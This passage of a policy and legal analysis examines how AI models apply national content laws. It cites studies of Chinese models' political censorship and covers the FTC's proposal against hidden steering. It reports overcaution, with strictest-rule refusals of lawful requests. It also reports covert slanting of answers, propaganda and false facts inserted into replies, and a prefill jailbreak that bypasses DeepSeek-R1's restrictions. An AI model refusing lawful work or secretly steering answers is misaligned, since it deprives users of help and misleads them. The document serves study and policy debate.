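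A more ambitious reply is to build protections that survive further training. Casper and colleagues review two main approaches, one of which is to leave dangerous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. Researchers have greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats this way. One team's filter needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. A filter another team tried on OpenAI's gpt-oss didn't work, so success seems to depend on the details.

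The other approach is to train the model to resist later changes, though Casper and colleagues think this can at most make harmful retraining take more effort than it is worth.

So far, these results fit the shared core fairly well. Filtering limits technical knowledge more durably than it shapes a habit of refusing, so it could hinder someone building a biological weapon while leaving a ban on discussing Taiwan fairly easy to undo. But filtering would do little to stop a text model from writing sexual material about children, since that takes no specialised knowledge. And if researchers find a way to make refusals permanent, a developer could also use it to enforce its government's political rules, which deployers could not then remove.

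### Deployers who don't know what to look for

A deployer can correct only the restrictions it knows about, and small companies get little help. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card, the document that describes a model to its users, but only 75.2% included safety-specific information, and it was often hard to find among other material.

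A host also learns little about how a model handles one subject by testing it on another. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) put harmful requests to five unmodified open-weight models and found that they complied with 14.7% of those about trafficking but 85.7% of those about surveillance. A host that tested only requests about trafficking would underestimate how often the models comply with those about surveillance.

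Large companies can also miss restrictions, as Perplexity did, or leave them for others to fix. In January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia began offering DeepSeek-R1 to businesses through its own software. China Media Project tested a trial version and found no sign that Nvidia had adapted it. Nvidia describes trustworthy AI as a "shared responsibility" and expects the developers who use its services to adapt the models. But Nvidia charges $4,500 a year for each chip, so those developers might reasonably assume it had already adapted them.

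With shared tests such as Nous Research's 803 prompts, a small host could check the exact copy it plans to use without knowing much about Chinese politics. Buytaert would also make repositories responsible for showing where a model came from, so the host would at least know what to test for.

If developers left out political restrictions, there would be no hidden ones to find, and a deployer would need to understand only its own users and its own law. But careless deployers, who today may give their users a model that refuses too much, might then give them one that refuses too little. The company with the homework app in Jakarta, for example, might give ten-year-olds a model that refuses almost nothing. A shared core would prevent the worst results, and Indonesian officials could at least order the company to fix the rest, which they can't do with a developer in Hangzhou.

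## Where national content rules conflict and where they only differ

The choice between the four views matters only where national laws disagree about a request. Even then, a developer can usually comply with every country's law by having the model refuse, because most content laws forbid things. But the model then also refuses users whose own law allows the request.

### Six requests in eight countries

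The table gives the main legal provisions on six kinds of request. The words in brackets show who must comply: the speaker (whoever writes or publishes the content), the service (a platform or a company that runs a chatbot) or the maker (the model's developer). The European column uses German or French law, whichever is more specific. BNS stands for Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code since 2024. "Cybercrime Law" is the Emirates' Federal Decree-Law 34 of 2021.

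| Request | China | Germany or France | United States | Thailand | Turkey | India | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of the head of state | Crime if it incites subversion: Criminal Law art. 105 (speaker); Interim Measures art. 4 (service) | Lawful, but Germany punishes disparaging its president: Criminal Code s. 90 (speaker) | Lawful: First Amendment | Crime to insult the king: Criminal Code s. 112 (speaker); Computer Crime Act s. 15 (service) | Crime to insult the president: Criminal Code art. 299 (speaker); Law 5651 art. 8/A (service) | Lawful, within defamation law: BNS s. 356 (speaker) | Crime to mock the state or its institutions: Cybercrime Law art. 25 (speaker) |
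| Holocaust denial | No specific offence; ethnic hatred: Criminal Law art. 249 (speaker) | Crime: German Criminal Code s. 130(3); French press law of 1881 art. 24 bis (speaker) | Lawful: First Amendment | No specific offence | No specific offence; hatred: Criminal Code art. 216 (speaker) | No specific offence; enmity between groups: BNS s. 196 (speaker) | No specific offence; hatred: Decree-Law 34 of 2023 (speaker) |
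| Status of disputed territory | Crime to incite separatism: Criminal Law art. 103 (speaker); Interim Measures art. 4 (service) | Lawful | Lawful: First Amendment | No specific offence; sedition: Criminal Code s. 116 (speaker) | No specific offence; terrorist propaganda: Law 3713 art. 7 (speaker) | Crime to publish a map that departs from the official one: Criminal Law Amendment Act 1961 s. 2 (speaker); IT Act s. 69A (service) | No specific offence; harming national unity: Cybercrime Law art. 24 (speaker) |
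| Homosexuality, not sexually explicit | No criminal ban; a 2017 industry code restricts it in online video (service) | Lawful | Lawful: First Amendment | Lawful | No specific ban; obscenity: Criminal Code art. 226 (speaker) | Lawful | Risk under public morals offence: Cybercrime Law art. 34 (speaker) |
| Sexual images of real people without consent | Civil Code art. 1019 (speaker); Deep Synthesis Provisions art. 14 (service and maker) | Crime: French Criminal Code art. 226-8-1 (speaker) | Crime: TAKE IT DOWN Act 2025 (speaker and service) | Crime: Computer Crime Act s. 16 (speaker) | Crime: Criminal Code arts. 134 and 136 (speaker) | Crime: IT Act ss. 66E and 67A (speaker); IT Rules r. 3 (service) | Crime: Cybercrime Law art. 44 (speaker) |
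| Child sexual abuse material | Crime under obscenity law: Criminal Law arts. 363–364 (speaker) | Crime: German Criminal Code s. 184b (speaker) | Crime: 18 U.S.C. 2252A (speaker); duty to report: 2258A (service) | Crime: Criminal Code ss. 287/1 and 287/2 (speaker) | Crime: Criminal Code art. 226(3) (speaker) | Crime: IT Act s. 67B (speaker) | Crime: Federal Law 3 of 2016 (speaker) |

The last two rows show why supporters of a shared core of restrictions start with sexual abuse material. All seven jurisdictions restrict both kinds, although the details differ. For example, the US Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that Congress could not ban realistic sexual images of children made without real children, unless the images were obscene.

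The other four rows contain most of the disagreement. On Holocaust denial, for example, the countries that take neither the European nor the American approach have no specific offence, but could sometimes apply a general law against hatred to it.

These laws rarely bind the maker of a model. China's 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", its term for synthetic media, come closest. They require services that let users edit someone's face or voice, and those services' technical suppliers, to prompt users to get that person's consent. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make abusive sexual images doesn't cover the models inside them. A developer who only publishes a text model's weights might worry about being treated as an accomplice, but none of the provisions in the table specifies what the model must refuse.

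Many of the speech offences also require publication. German law punishes denying the Holocaust publicly or at a meeting, and exempts teaching and research. Somebody in Munich who asks a model for a denier's pamphlet and then deletes it has probably committed no offence. A built-in refusal applies before anyone knows whether the user will publish the result, so it blocks more than the law it is based on prohibits. By contrast, making or possessing child sexual abuse material is usually a crime in itself.

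### Proceedings over Grok's answers

Authorities in several countries have had to decide whom to pursue when a chatbot writes something illegal. Most of these cases concern Grok, xAI's chatbot, which posts answers publicly on the social network X.

In July 2025 Grok posted insults about President Erdoğan and Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. An Ankara court ordered X to block about 50 posts in Turkey, but the order did not cover the model itself. Prosecutors opened an investigation and had announced no charges by the end of 2025.

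In France, Grok generated a post in November 2025 saying that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X. In January 2026 they extended the investigation to sexual images that Grok had made of real people without their consent. Investigators searched X's Paris office in February, and the prosecutors summoned Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April. The case was still under investigation that spring, so no court had decided whether a company can commit the French offence of denial through a chatbot.

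In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court faced a similar question about an ordinary falsehood. It provisionally barred xAI from repeating Grok's false claim that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact, and treated the post as xAI's own statement.

In all three countries, the authorities could pursue a company that ran the chatbot and could change its answers. If a German host had run the same model from downloaded weights, the host would have been the obvious defendant. The developer would have had little direct legal reason to train the model to refuse, although it might still have done so to protect its reputation or its own hosted service.

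### What counts as a true conflict

American courts define a conflict between two countries' laws narrowly, following *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California*, a 1993 US Supreme Court case. Several American states and private companies accused insurers of conspiring to limit the cover that businesses could buy. Some of the defendants were London reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies. The reinsurers argued that an American court should decline jurisdiction over them out of comity, or respect for another country's laws, because British law allowed what they had done.

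The Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. According to LexPlug's *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California*, Justice Souter's majority opinion held that a true conflict exists only if a company subject to both countries' laws cannot comply with both. Britain permitted the agreements but didn't require them, so the reinsurers could have obeyed American law without breaking British law.

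Chinese vitamin C manufacturers later met this standard. American buyers accused them of fixing prices, and the manufacturers replied that Chinese law had required them to. In 2021 a federal appeals court agreed and ordered the case dismissed, because the companies could not have obeyed both countries' laws. A Chinese developer using this defence for a political restriction would have to show that Chinese law required the restriction in the exported weights, but the text of the Interim Measures does not require this.

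By this definition, Thai and Australian law do not truly conflict over the leaflet about the king of Thailand. Thailand forbids insults to the king, and Australia permits the leaflet but doesn't oblige anyone to write it. A model that refuses to write it complies with both laws.

Maps are a harder example. China and India both claim Arunachal Pradesh, a state that India governs. India punishes people for publishing maps that depart from its official boundaries, and China's map regulations require publishers to follow China's. No map of the whole border can satisfy both countries. But neither country requires a chatbot to draw one, so a model can still comply with both countries' laws by refusing.

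The *Hartford Fire* definition suits a court deciding whether a defendant could have obeyed the law. It is less useful for judging what happens to users, because it gives no weight to a country's decision to leave people free. Justice Scalia, in dissent, would have given that decision more weight by asking whether it was reasonable to apply American law when Britain had closer ties to the reinsurers and its own system for regulating them. A similar argument would support the organiser in Brisbane. Australia has chosen to let people criticise foreign monarchs, and a refusal based on Thai law frustrates that choice even though no company has broken a rule.

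### Why refusing looks safe

A company may face a fine, a blocked service or a criminal investigation for writing an illegal insult, but refusing a lawful request usually only annoys a customer. This gives a cautious developer a reason to adopt a strictest-rule policy, a single set of restrictions covering whatever any of the relevant countries forbids.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer serves five countries, each of which forbids 2% of requests, with no overlap. A strictest-rule policy refuses anything that any of the five forbids, which is 100 out of every 1,000 requests, or 10%. A user's own country forbids only 20 of those 100. The other 80 refusals, or 8% of all requests, have no basis in her country's law.

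The result depends on how much the bans overlap. If all the countries forbid the same share *s* of requests, and each of *n* countries also forbids a share *u* that no other country forbids, a model under the policy refuses *s* + *nu* of all requests. In each country, (*n* − 1)*u* of all requests are lawful but still refused. The next table applies this to a few cases, again with invented numbers.

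| Invented case | Requests refused | Lawful requests each user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Five countries, each forbidding a different 2% | 10% | 8% |
| Five countries, with 1% forbidden by all and 1% by each alone | 6% | 4% |
| Twenty countries, each forbidding a different 2% | 40% | 38% |
| Five countries, each forbidding a different 2%, with the developer refusing another 1% around each ban to be safe | 15% | 13% |

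In the second case, overlap halves the loss because the shared ban already applies to everyone. The last case is closer to how models behave, since a developer can't train a model to refuse exactly what a statute bans.

The calculation probably overstates the loss for most people, because it assumes that users everywhere ask the same questions. Few people in Australia ask about the Thai king in a typical year. But those who do are likely to include Thai students, exiles and journalists, for whom the refusals could be a serious obstacle, and an average over all users would hide this.

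Developers also have reasons not to adopt the full policy. Customers dislike refusals and can easily switch to a competitor's model. A developer with no business in Thailand has little to fear from a Thai prosecutor, even if prosecution is possible in theory.

A model can also avoid a request without refusing it. In a report for a free-speech think tank at Vanderbilt University (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025), Princeton researchers Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro generated opinion questions from news headlines, asked models to write social media posts answering yes or no, and had GPT-4o check which side each post took. The models never refused outright. But when asked for posts answering no, DeepSeek and GPT each answered yes 22% of the time. When asked for posts answering yes, GPT answered no 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%.

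The reversals varied by subject. GPT resisted arguments against free speech, and DeepSeek resisted the claim that China is destabilising the Middle East. The researchers infer that the differences come mainly from the companies' design choices, because they think the models' training texts are probably similar. The experiment provides no evidence that any law caused the reversals, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some posts. Still, a user who asks for one argument and receives the opposite has a different complaint from a user who gets a refusal, and American regulators have begun to treat the first complaint as a consumer protection matter.

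### The American proposal on hidden steering

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In July 2026 it published its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a proposal to apply that ban to companies that secretly steer a model's answers. President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to prepare a statement. According to the FTC's press release, the commissioners voted 2-0 to publish the proposal.

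AI companies market their products as tools for solving problems, and the FTC treats this as a promise, partly explicit and partly implied, that a model will try to give the best answer it can. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's decision. The FTC regards hidden steering as material because people rely on the answers. It cites a developer's finding that users accept them without further checking more than 90% of the time.

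The company's motive makes no difference. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) lists the FTC's examples of hidden steering, which include adjusting factual answers to fit an ideology and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. Honest mistakes don't count as hidden steering, although a company could still deceive people by understating how often its model makes them.

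The proposal also exempts cybersecurity measures and limits on speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect, according to *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the law firm ZwillGen. A developer should therefore face no trouble if its model refuses to make child sexual abuse material. Holocaust denial and insults to the Thai king are mostly protected speech in the United States, so the exemption doesn't appear to cover a German or Thai rule that a developer applies to American users.

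This partly corrects the lopsided risk, because a developer who quietly applies the strictest rule to everyone could now face a penalty for refusing too much. But the FTC objects to concealment, not to refusal. It might accept a model that openly declines to discuss a subject without naming the law behind the refusal, because the user at least knows that the model is withholding an answer, whereas a fluent answer with a hidden slant gives no warning.

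The proposal also has little legal force so far. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) describes a policy statement as the FTC's least binding tool, and notes that the agency doesn't normally ask for comments on a draft. Almost all the examples of steering are hypothetical. Public comments closed on 31 July 2026, and at the end of August the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the document as proposed. That listing doesn't rule out a final version, which would appear as a separate notice.

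### Colorado and the disclosure route

The FTC applies the same reasoning to US state laws, and its main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. Colorado enacted a revised version on 14 May 2026, according to Inside Privacy (2026). The FTC is concerned that the Act can make an AI company liable when customers use its product in ways that produce discriminatory results. A company that sells a model for screening job applicants might alter the model's recommendations to avoid that liability, and the FTC would treat the change as deceptive if the company hid it.

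The agency also argues that federal law overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive consumers. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) quotes its view that such a law "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. The general claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish that Colorado's law is an example, because a duty to avoid discrimination doesn't require a company to keep quiet about how it does so.

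The FTC's own proposal offers a way to satisfy both laws. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* suggests that a company could follow Colorado's law and tell users, clearly and repeatedly, that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of what they would otherwise expect. If that works, there is no true conflict in the *Hartford Fire* sense, because a company can obey both laws.

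Conflicts between federal and state law have their own rules, however. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that federal law can also override a state law that obstructs its purpose, even if a company could obey both. The FTC might argue that Colorado's law encourages changes that companies would struggle to disclose fully. The firm expects states to contest this argument, which only a court can settle.

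The disclosure would have to be prominent. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a notice that later advertising contradicts. The further an answer departs from what users expect, the more visible the notice must be. Arnold & Porter asks whether a general statement that a model complies with applicable laws would be enough. It probably shouldn't be for a foreign restriction, since an American reading it would think of American law.

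Critics doubt that courts would accept any of this. The American advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue in a joint submission, *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), that training a model involves editorial choices that the First Amendment protects. They compare the policy to one under which a newspaper that put an undisclosed ideology ahead of accuracy would have to change its editing or carry a permanent disclaimer in a form acceptable to the government. They say a compulsory disclaimer would also violate free speech, and warn that a future Commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

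Both critiques also object that no neutral model exists for the FTC to use as a baseline, because post-training always involves choices about what makes a good answer. ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. None of these lists could reasonably be called deceptive.

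This objection is strong against a general duty to be accurate, but weaker against restrictions that a developer adds for a government. If a company trains a model on examples that give the official position on Taiwan, a regulator doesn't need to know the perfect answer about Taiwan to ask whether the company disclosed this to its users. The regulator could examine the training instructions, if it could get them.

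### Foreign rules applied to Americans

The FTC had raised the issue of foreign speech laws a year earlier, when its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies on 21 August 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which all develop AI models, were among the recipients, according to the FTC's announcement. Ferguson warned that some companies might be suppressing Americans' speech because a foreign government had required it, requested it or seemed likely to request it.

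The letters were mainly about online platforms and encryption. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Sovereignty, Security, and Speech*, they named the EU's Digital Services Act and two British statutes, the Online Safety Act and the Investigatory Powers Act. *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes a warning that a company may violate Section 5 of the FTC Act if it writes a policy to comply with a foreign law and then applies it to users in the United States. That warning would also apply to a strictest-rule policy for AI.

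A letter from the chairman is a warning and creates no new duty. The companies could also avoid the problem by hiding a post in Europe and leaving it up in America. A developer who publishes a single set of weights can't separate users by region, so the same warning would be harder to comply with.

The letters and the July 2026 proposal could create a true conflict with the rules of countries that require a slant and forbid companies to reveal it. Suppose Chinese officials require a model to give the official account of the 1989 protests and treat a public notice about that requirement as harmful to the nation's image, while the FTC requires the same notice for American users. A developer supplying one version to both countries could not satisfy both governments. Making the model refuse to answer might not help, because China's recommended tests penalise a model that refuses too many questions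 it should answer. The developer could avoid the conflict by publishing a second version, so the conflict comes partly from its decision to use the same weights everywhere.

India has a more limited secrecy rule. Its 2009 rules on blocking online content require strict confidentiality about government blocking requests and the action taken on them. A company could not publish such a request, but it could probably tell users that its model avoids a certain subject without revealing that an official had asked. Conflict is unavoidable only if one country requires the company to disclose the specific information that another requires it to conceal.

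### What disclosure could mean for a downloaded file

A developer that publishes weights cannot show a notice beside every answer, as a company that runs a chatbot can, because it does not control the interface where the answers appear. The people who use the model may never see the developer's name.

The easiest place for a disclosure is the model card, which could state that the developer trained the model to follow Chinese law on Taiwan and the 1989 protests in every language. This might be enough for the engineers who download the model. Under its long-standing policy on deception, the FTC judges a practice aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. An engineer choosing a model can be expected to read its documentation, but a customer of the engineer's company cannot.

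*Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, asks the agency to go further and count undisclosed influence from hostile governments as a material omission. Companies would keep records of their major data sources and label answers that rely heavily on an adversarial state's media. FDD compares this to the existing rule that people who recommend a product must disclose their connections with its seller.

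Keeping records would work for published weights, because a developer could release a summary with them. Labelling individual answers would be much harder. A chatbot that searches the web can list the pages it used, but a model answering from its weights alone usually can't trace a sentence to particular training documents. The proposal also covers only hostile governments, so an American would not learn from it that a refusal came from German or Thai law.

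A developer could instead train the model to give the notice itself. When someone asked about Taiwan, the model would add that its developer had trained it to follow Chinese law on the subject. Every unaltered copy would then include both the restriction and the notice. But a host could switch the notice off with a system prompt, and the model might add it to answers that don't need it or omit it from ones that do.

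That leaves the host, which writes the advertisements and controls what customers see. Arnold & Porter warns that the FTC's policy could create risks for companies that fine-tune or deploy someone else's model, even if they can't control many of its features. The theory is hard to apply to these companies because it concerns deliberate steering, and a host may not know that the weights are slanted. Ordinary advertising law is easier to apply. The FTC has long required companies to have evidence for their claims, and ZwillGen argues that this requirement is sufficient for AI. If an American host advertised a Chinese model as unbiased without testing it, the FTC could more easily pursue the host for that unsupported claim than for how a developer in Hangzhou trained the weights.

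## What tests show about restrictions that travel with the weights

A regulator deciding whether to pursue a host or a developer needs to know where a restriction came from, and a host needs to know which restrictions come with a model it downloads. Researchers have tested for these restrictions mainly in Chinese models, and they know much more about what those models refuse or slant than about why they do so.

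### In the weights or in the service

The most direct test is to run a model's published weights without the developer's filters and instructions. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 this way in *R1dacted*. They drew up a list of 96 sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They collected questions on these topics from Reddit and Twitter, and had GPT-4o write more. They threw out questions that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, so that a refusal to explain bomb-making would not count as political censorship. They kept the 10,030 remaining English questions that R1 censored.

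That figure shows the restrictions are in the weights, but it isn't a refusal rate, because the researchers discarded every question that R1 answered properly. To get a rate, they had another model write 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics. The lowest rate was 67%, on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign of the late 1950s.

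Only 2.7% of R1's 10,030 censored answers were refusals. In the rest, the model skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for instance, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China's "sacred territory".

The researchers also found an easy way around the restriction. When they began R1's reasoning for it with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them if necessary, the model reasoned and answered normally in 97.86% of cases. So the weights contained the information as well as the restriction on giving it. R1 also summarised and translated articles on the same subjects without any sign of censorship, so a user who would probably get a stock answer when asking what happened in Tiananmen Square could still get a translation of an article about the killings.

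R1 isn't typical of all Chinese models. When Naseh and colleagues put the same 10,030 questions to DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, it censored 13.4%. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the questions when the researchers ran it themselves, but it was much stricter on Alibaba's own website. The comparison overstates how unusual R1 is, because the researchers chose questions that R1 had censored, and the count for QwQ-32B may leave out slanted answers. Even so, DeepSeek seems to have put more of its restrictions in R1's weights and Alibaba more of its own in its website, though both companies are under the same Chinese law.

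### What the companies' own services add

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied the filters that companies put around their models. In March 2025 they typed 80 questions into five Chinese chat services, in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated this five times. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and each service, which let them see when a block occurred.

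Some blocks came before the question reached the model, and others came after the service had searched the web or while the model was answering. In the last case, the browser had often received most of the answer before an error message replaced it. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", Alibaba's chatbot Qwen named Xi Jinping, and the website then replaced the answer with a "content security warning". Somebody running the same model without the filter would have seen the answer.

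Of the 240 versions of the questions, Baidu's service blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14. The services blocked questions very consistently from one run to the next, but they blocked answers less consistently because the model worded its answer differently each time and did not always use a phrase that set off the filter.

These filters also affect foreigners who use the companies' websites. Ablove and colleagues tested the five services from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and four blocked the same questions on input in all three places. But a German host that downloads one of the models does not get the filters, so anyone who assumes that the weights behave like the Chinese company's website will overestimate the restrictions the host is importing.

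The researchers think that companies rely on filters because training alone is too unreliable to satisfy the law. They asked Qwen five times in simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had been dismissed. One answer denied that he had been dismissed and described a normal rotation of officials, while the other four discussed his dismissal openly. DeepSeek's model also refused some questions without any filter, but not every time.

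The current Chinese standard took effect eight months after these tests. It appears to count what the model generates before any filter, so companies may since have moved more of their restrictions into the weights. An up-to-date answer would require asking one current model the same questions through its website and in its downloaded version.

### Changing only the country

Liu and colleagues used newer models and a different method. They wrote 216 political requests on 18 topics, such as a pension reform or rules on online speech. Half asked for help organising something lawful and peaceful, such as a petition or a strike, and the other half for help with research and writing that the user would do alone. Half of the requests supported the government and half opposed it. Each request came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in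 the names of the cities and the government.

| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in another country | Refused when set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The design rules out the possibility that the Chinese models are just cautious about politics in general. For example, Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in Canada, but for Chinese cities it declined to help and pointed the user towards official channels.

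The study is less useful for deciding whether the restriction is in the weights or in the service that runs them. The researchers counted a block by a company's content-review system as a refusal, and they state that their experiments cannot separate the effects of the weights from those of the service. The gap among the two open-weight models suggests that some of the effect is in the weights. But there are only two models in that group, both small and fairly old, and the combined figure doesn't show how each one behaved.

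Together with the R1 results, this makes it very likely that at least some published weights carry Chinese political restrictions, though the extent varies by model.

### Chinese speakers abroad

How often people outside China encounter these restrictions depends heavily on the language they write in. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST, measures how often a model's answers agree with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic.

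An organiser in Brisbane who writes in English would therefore get noticeably freer answers from this model than a neighbour who writes in Chinese, although Australian law gives both the same rights. Language is also a poor guide to where someone is, since millions of people in Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore write in Chinese, and the Interim Measures don't apply to services offered only to them.

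Moonshot may not have intended this. A company that tests its model mostly in Chinese will correct the Chinese answers most thoroughly, and the Chinese training text probably already contains more of the official position. Naseh and colleagues also found uneven coverage in R1, which censored 99.6% of their 10,030 questions when they were translated into Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. They suggest that DeepSeek may have paid less attention to some languages during training.

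The language of a request can also change the form of a restriction. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested mostly refused outright in English. In Chinese they more often avoided the request, by recommending official channels or qualifying the answer so heavily that it was little help. Such answers made up 23% of the Chinese-language responses to political requests, compared with about 2% in English. A test that counted only refusals would make the models look more open in Chinese than they are.

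Older research found that language mattered less than the developer's country. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events that censors had suppressed on social media, subjects in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

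When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models, so English speakers were getting many of the refusals too.

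Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models people download today. The researchers also reached the models through online programming interfaces, which may include a company's filters. Their examples of false answers are still useful. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Someone who asks because they don't know who Liu was will not notice the mistake.

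CAISI tested three DeepSeek models before Kimi. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models in the comparison. The announcement also quotes the US commerce secretary on why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous", so the agency was promoting a policy as well as reporting a measurement. CAISI used a larger set of questions for Kimi, and the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Like Nous Research's test, neither evaluation would reveal a slant towards the American government's own positions.

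### Questions about other countries

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, suggests that Chinese restrictions may also affect people who aren't asking about China. In April 2026 its author asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries, on subjects from cooking to human rights, and treated Taiwan as a separate case. Another AI model, Claude, scored each answer by how far material about China had displaced the country in the question.

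When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with a sentence about Australia and then described China's commitment to peaceful development under the leadership of the Communist Party. Of the 5,760 answers in English, 551 (just under 10%) contained a substantial amount of such material. About two thirds of those barely discussed the country in question.

The subject mattered much more than the country. Questions about food, geography and education caused no trouble, while questions about political opposition, press freedom and ethnic minorities often did, whether or not the country was friendly to China. The table shows how often each model substantially inserted Chinese government material on the ten worst topics.

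| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

Even nonpolitical questions about Taiwan triggered the restrictions. Qwen's answer to a question about Taiwan's national cuisine began with the claim that the island is an inalienable part of China. Across all 40 subjects, 81% of the answers about Taiwan contained a substantial amount of official Chinese material.

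No Chinese rule obviously requires a model to discuss the Communist Party when someone asks about Australia. A likely explanation is that the developer trained the model on approved answers to questions about human rights and opposition in China, and the model now gives similar answers whenever those words come up. If so, the restriction affects many people who have no interest in China, such as an Estonian student writing about Estonian minorities.

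The study can't show that the problem is in the weights, because it used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosting companies that may add their own instructions or run modified versions of the models. It also relied on only one answer per question in each language. CEIAS describes the results as what a typical OpenRouter user might see and leaves open how the models behave when run locally. A German host could settle this for its own purposes by running a few dozen of the questions on its own servers.

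Political restrictions may even affect the code a model writes. According to a CEIAS summary, the American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Mentioning a politically sensitive detail, such as the program's use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50%. If that is a relative increase, the rate could reach about 28%. CrowdStrike sells protection against such flaws and so benefits from concern about them. The cause is also unclear, and an accidental side effect of training seems at least as plausible as deliberate sabotage. No law requires insecure code, so a developer or host checking a model against legal requirements would not think to look for it.

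### Is Chinese law the cause?

Chinese models probably censor political subjects in large part because Chinese law requires their developers to make them do so, but nobody has shown this directly. Chinese and American models also differ in their training text, developers and customers.

Pan and Xu tried to rule out some other explanations. They found that changing the model mattered more than changing the language of a question, which suggests that Chinese training text isn't the whole explanation. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. If Chinese companies simply had weaker technology or different customers, their models should do worse on harmless subjects too.

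Pan and Xu also noticed that ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. One would expect this if the Measures caused the refusals, but a single model is weak evidence, and ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its low number of refusals equally well. They say they have not established a causal link.

The results from Liu and colleagues fit the Chinese state's priorities more closely. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerate a lot of criticism but suppress posts that could lead to collective action. The Chinese models similarly refused 59.7% of requests for help with organising, compared with 32.6% of requests for help with one person's research and writing. They even refused 53.7% of requests to organise support for the government.

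Article 4 of the Interim Measures does not obviously forbid a lawful petition in favour of a government policy, so these refusals go beyond the published rule, as do the refusals of criticism that involves no organising. The models could distinguish such criticism from mobilisation. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, the three that completed the task correctly labelled 95% of the solitary criticism as involving no mobilisation.
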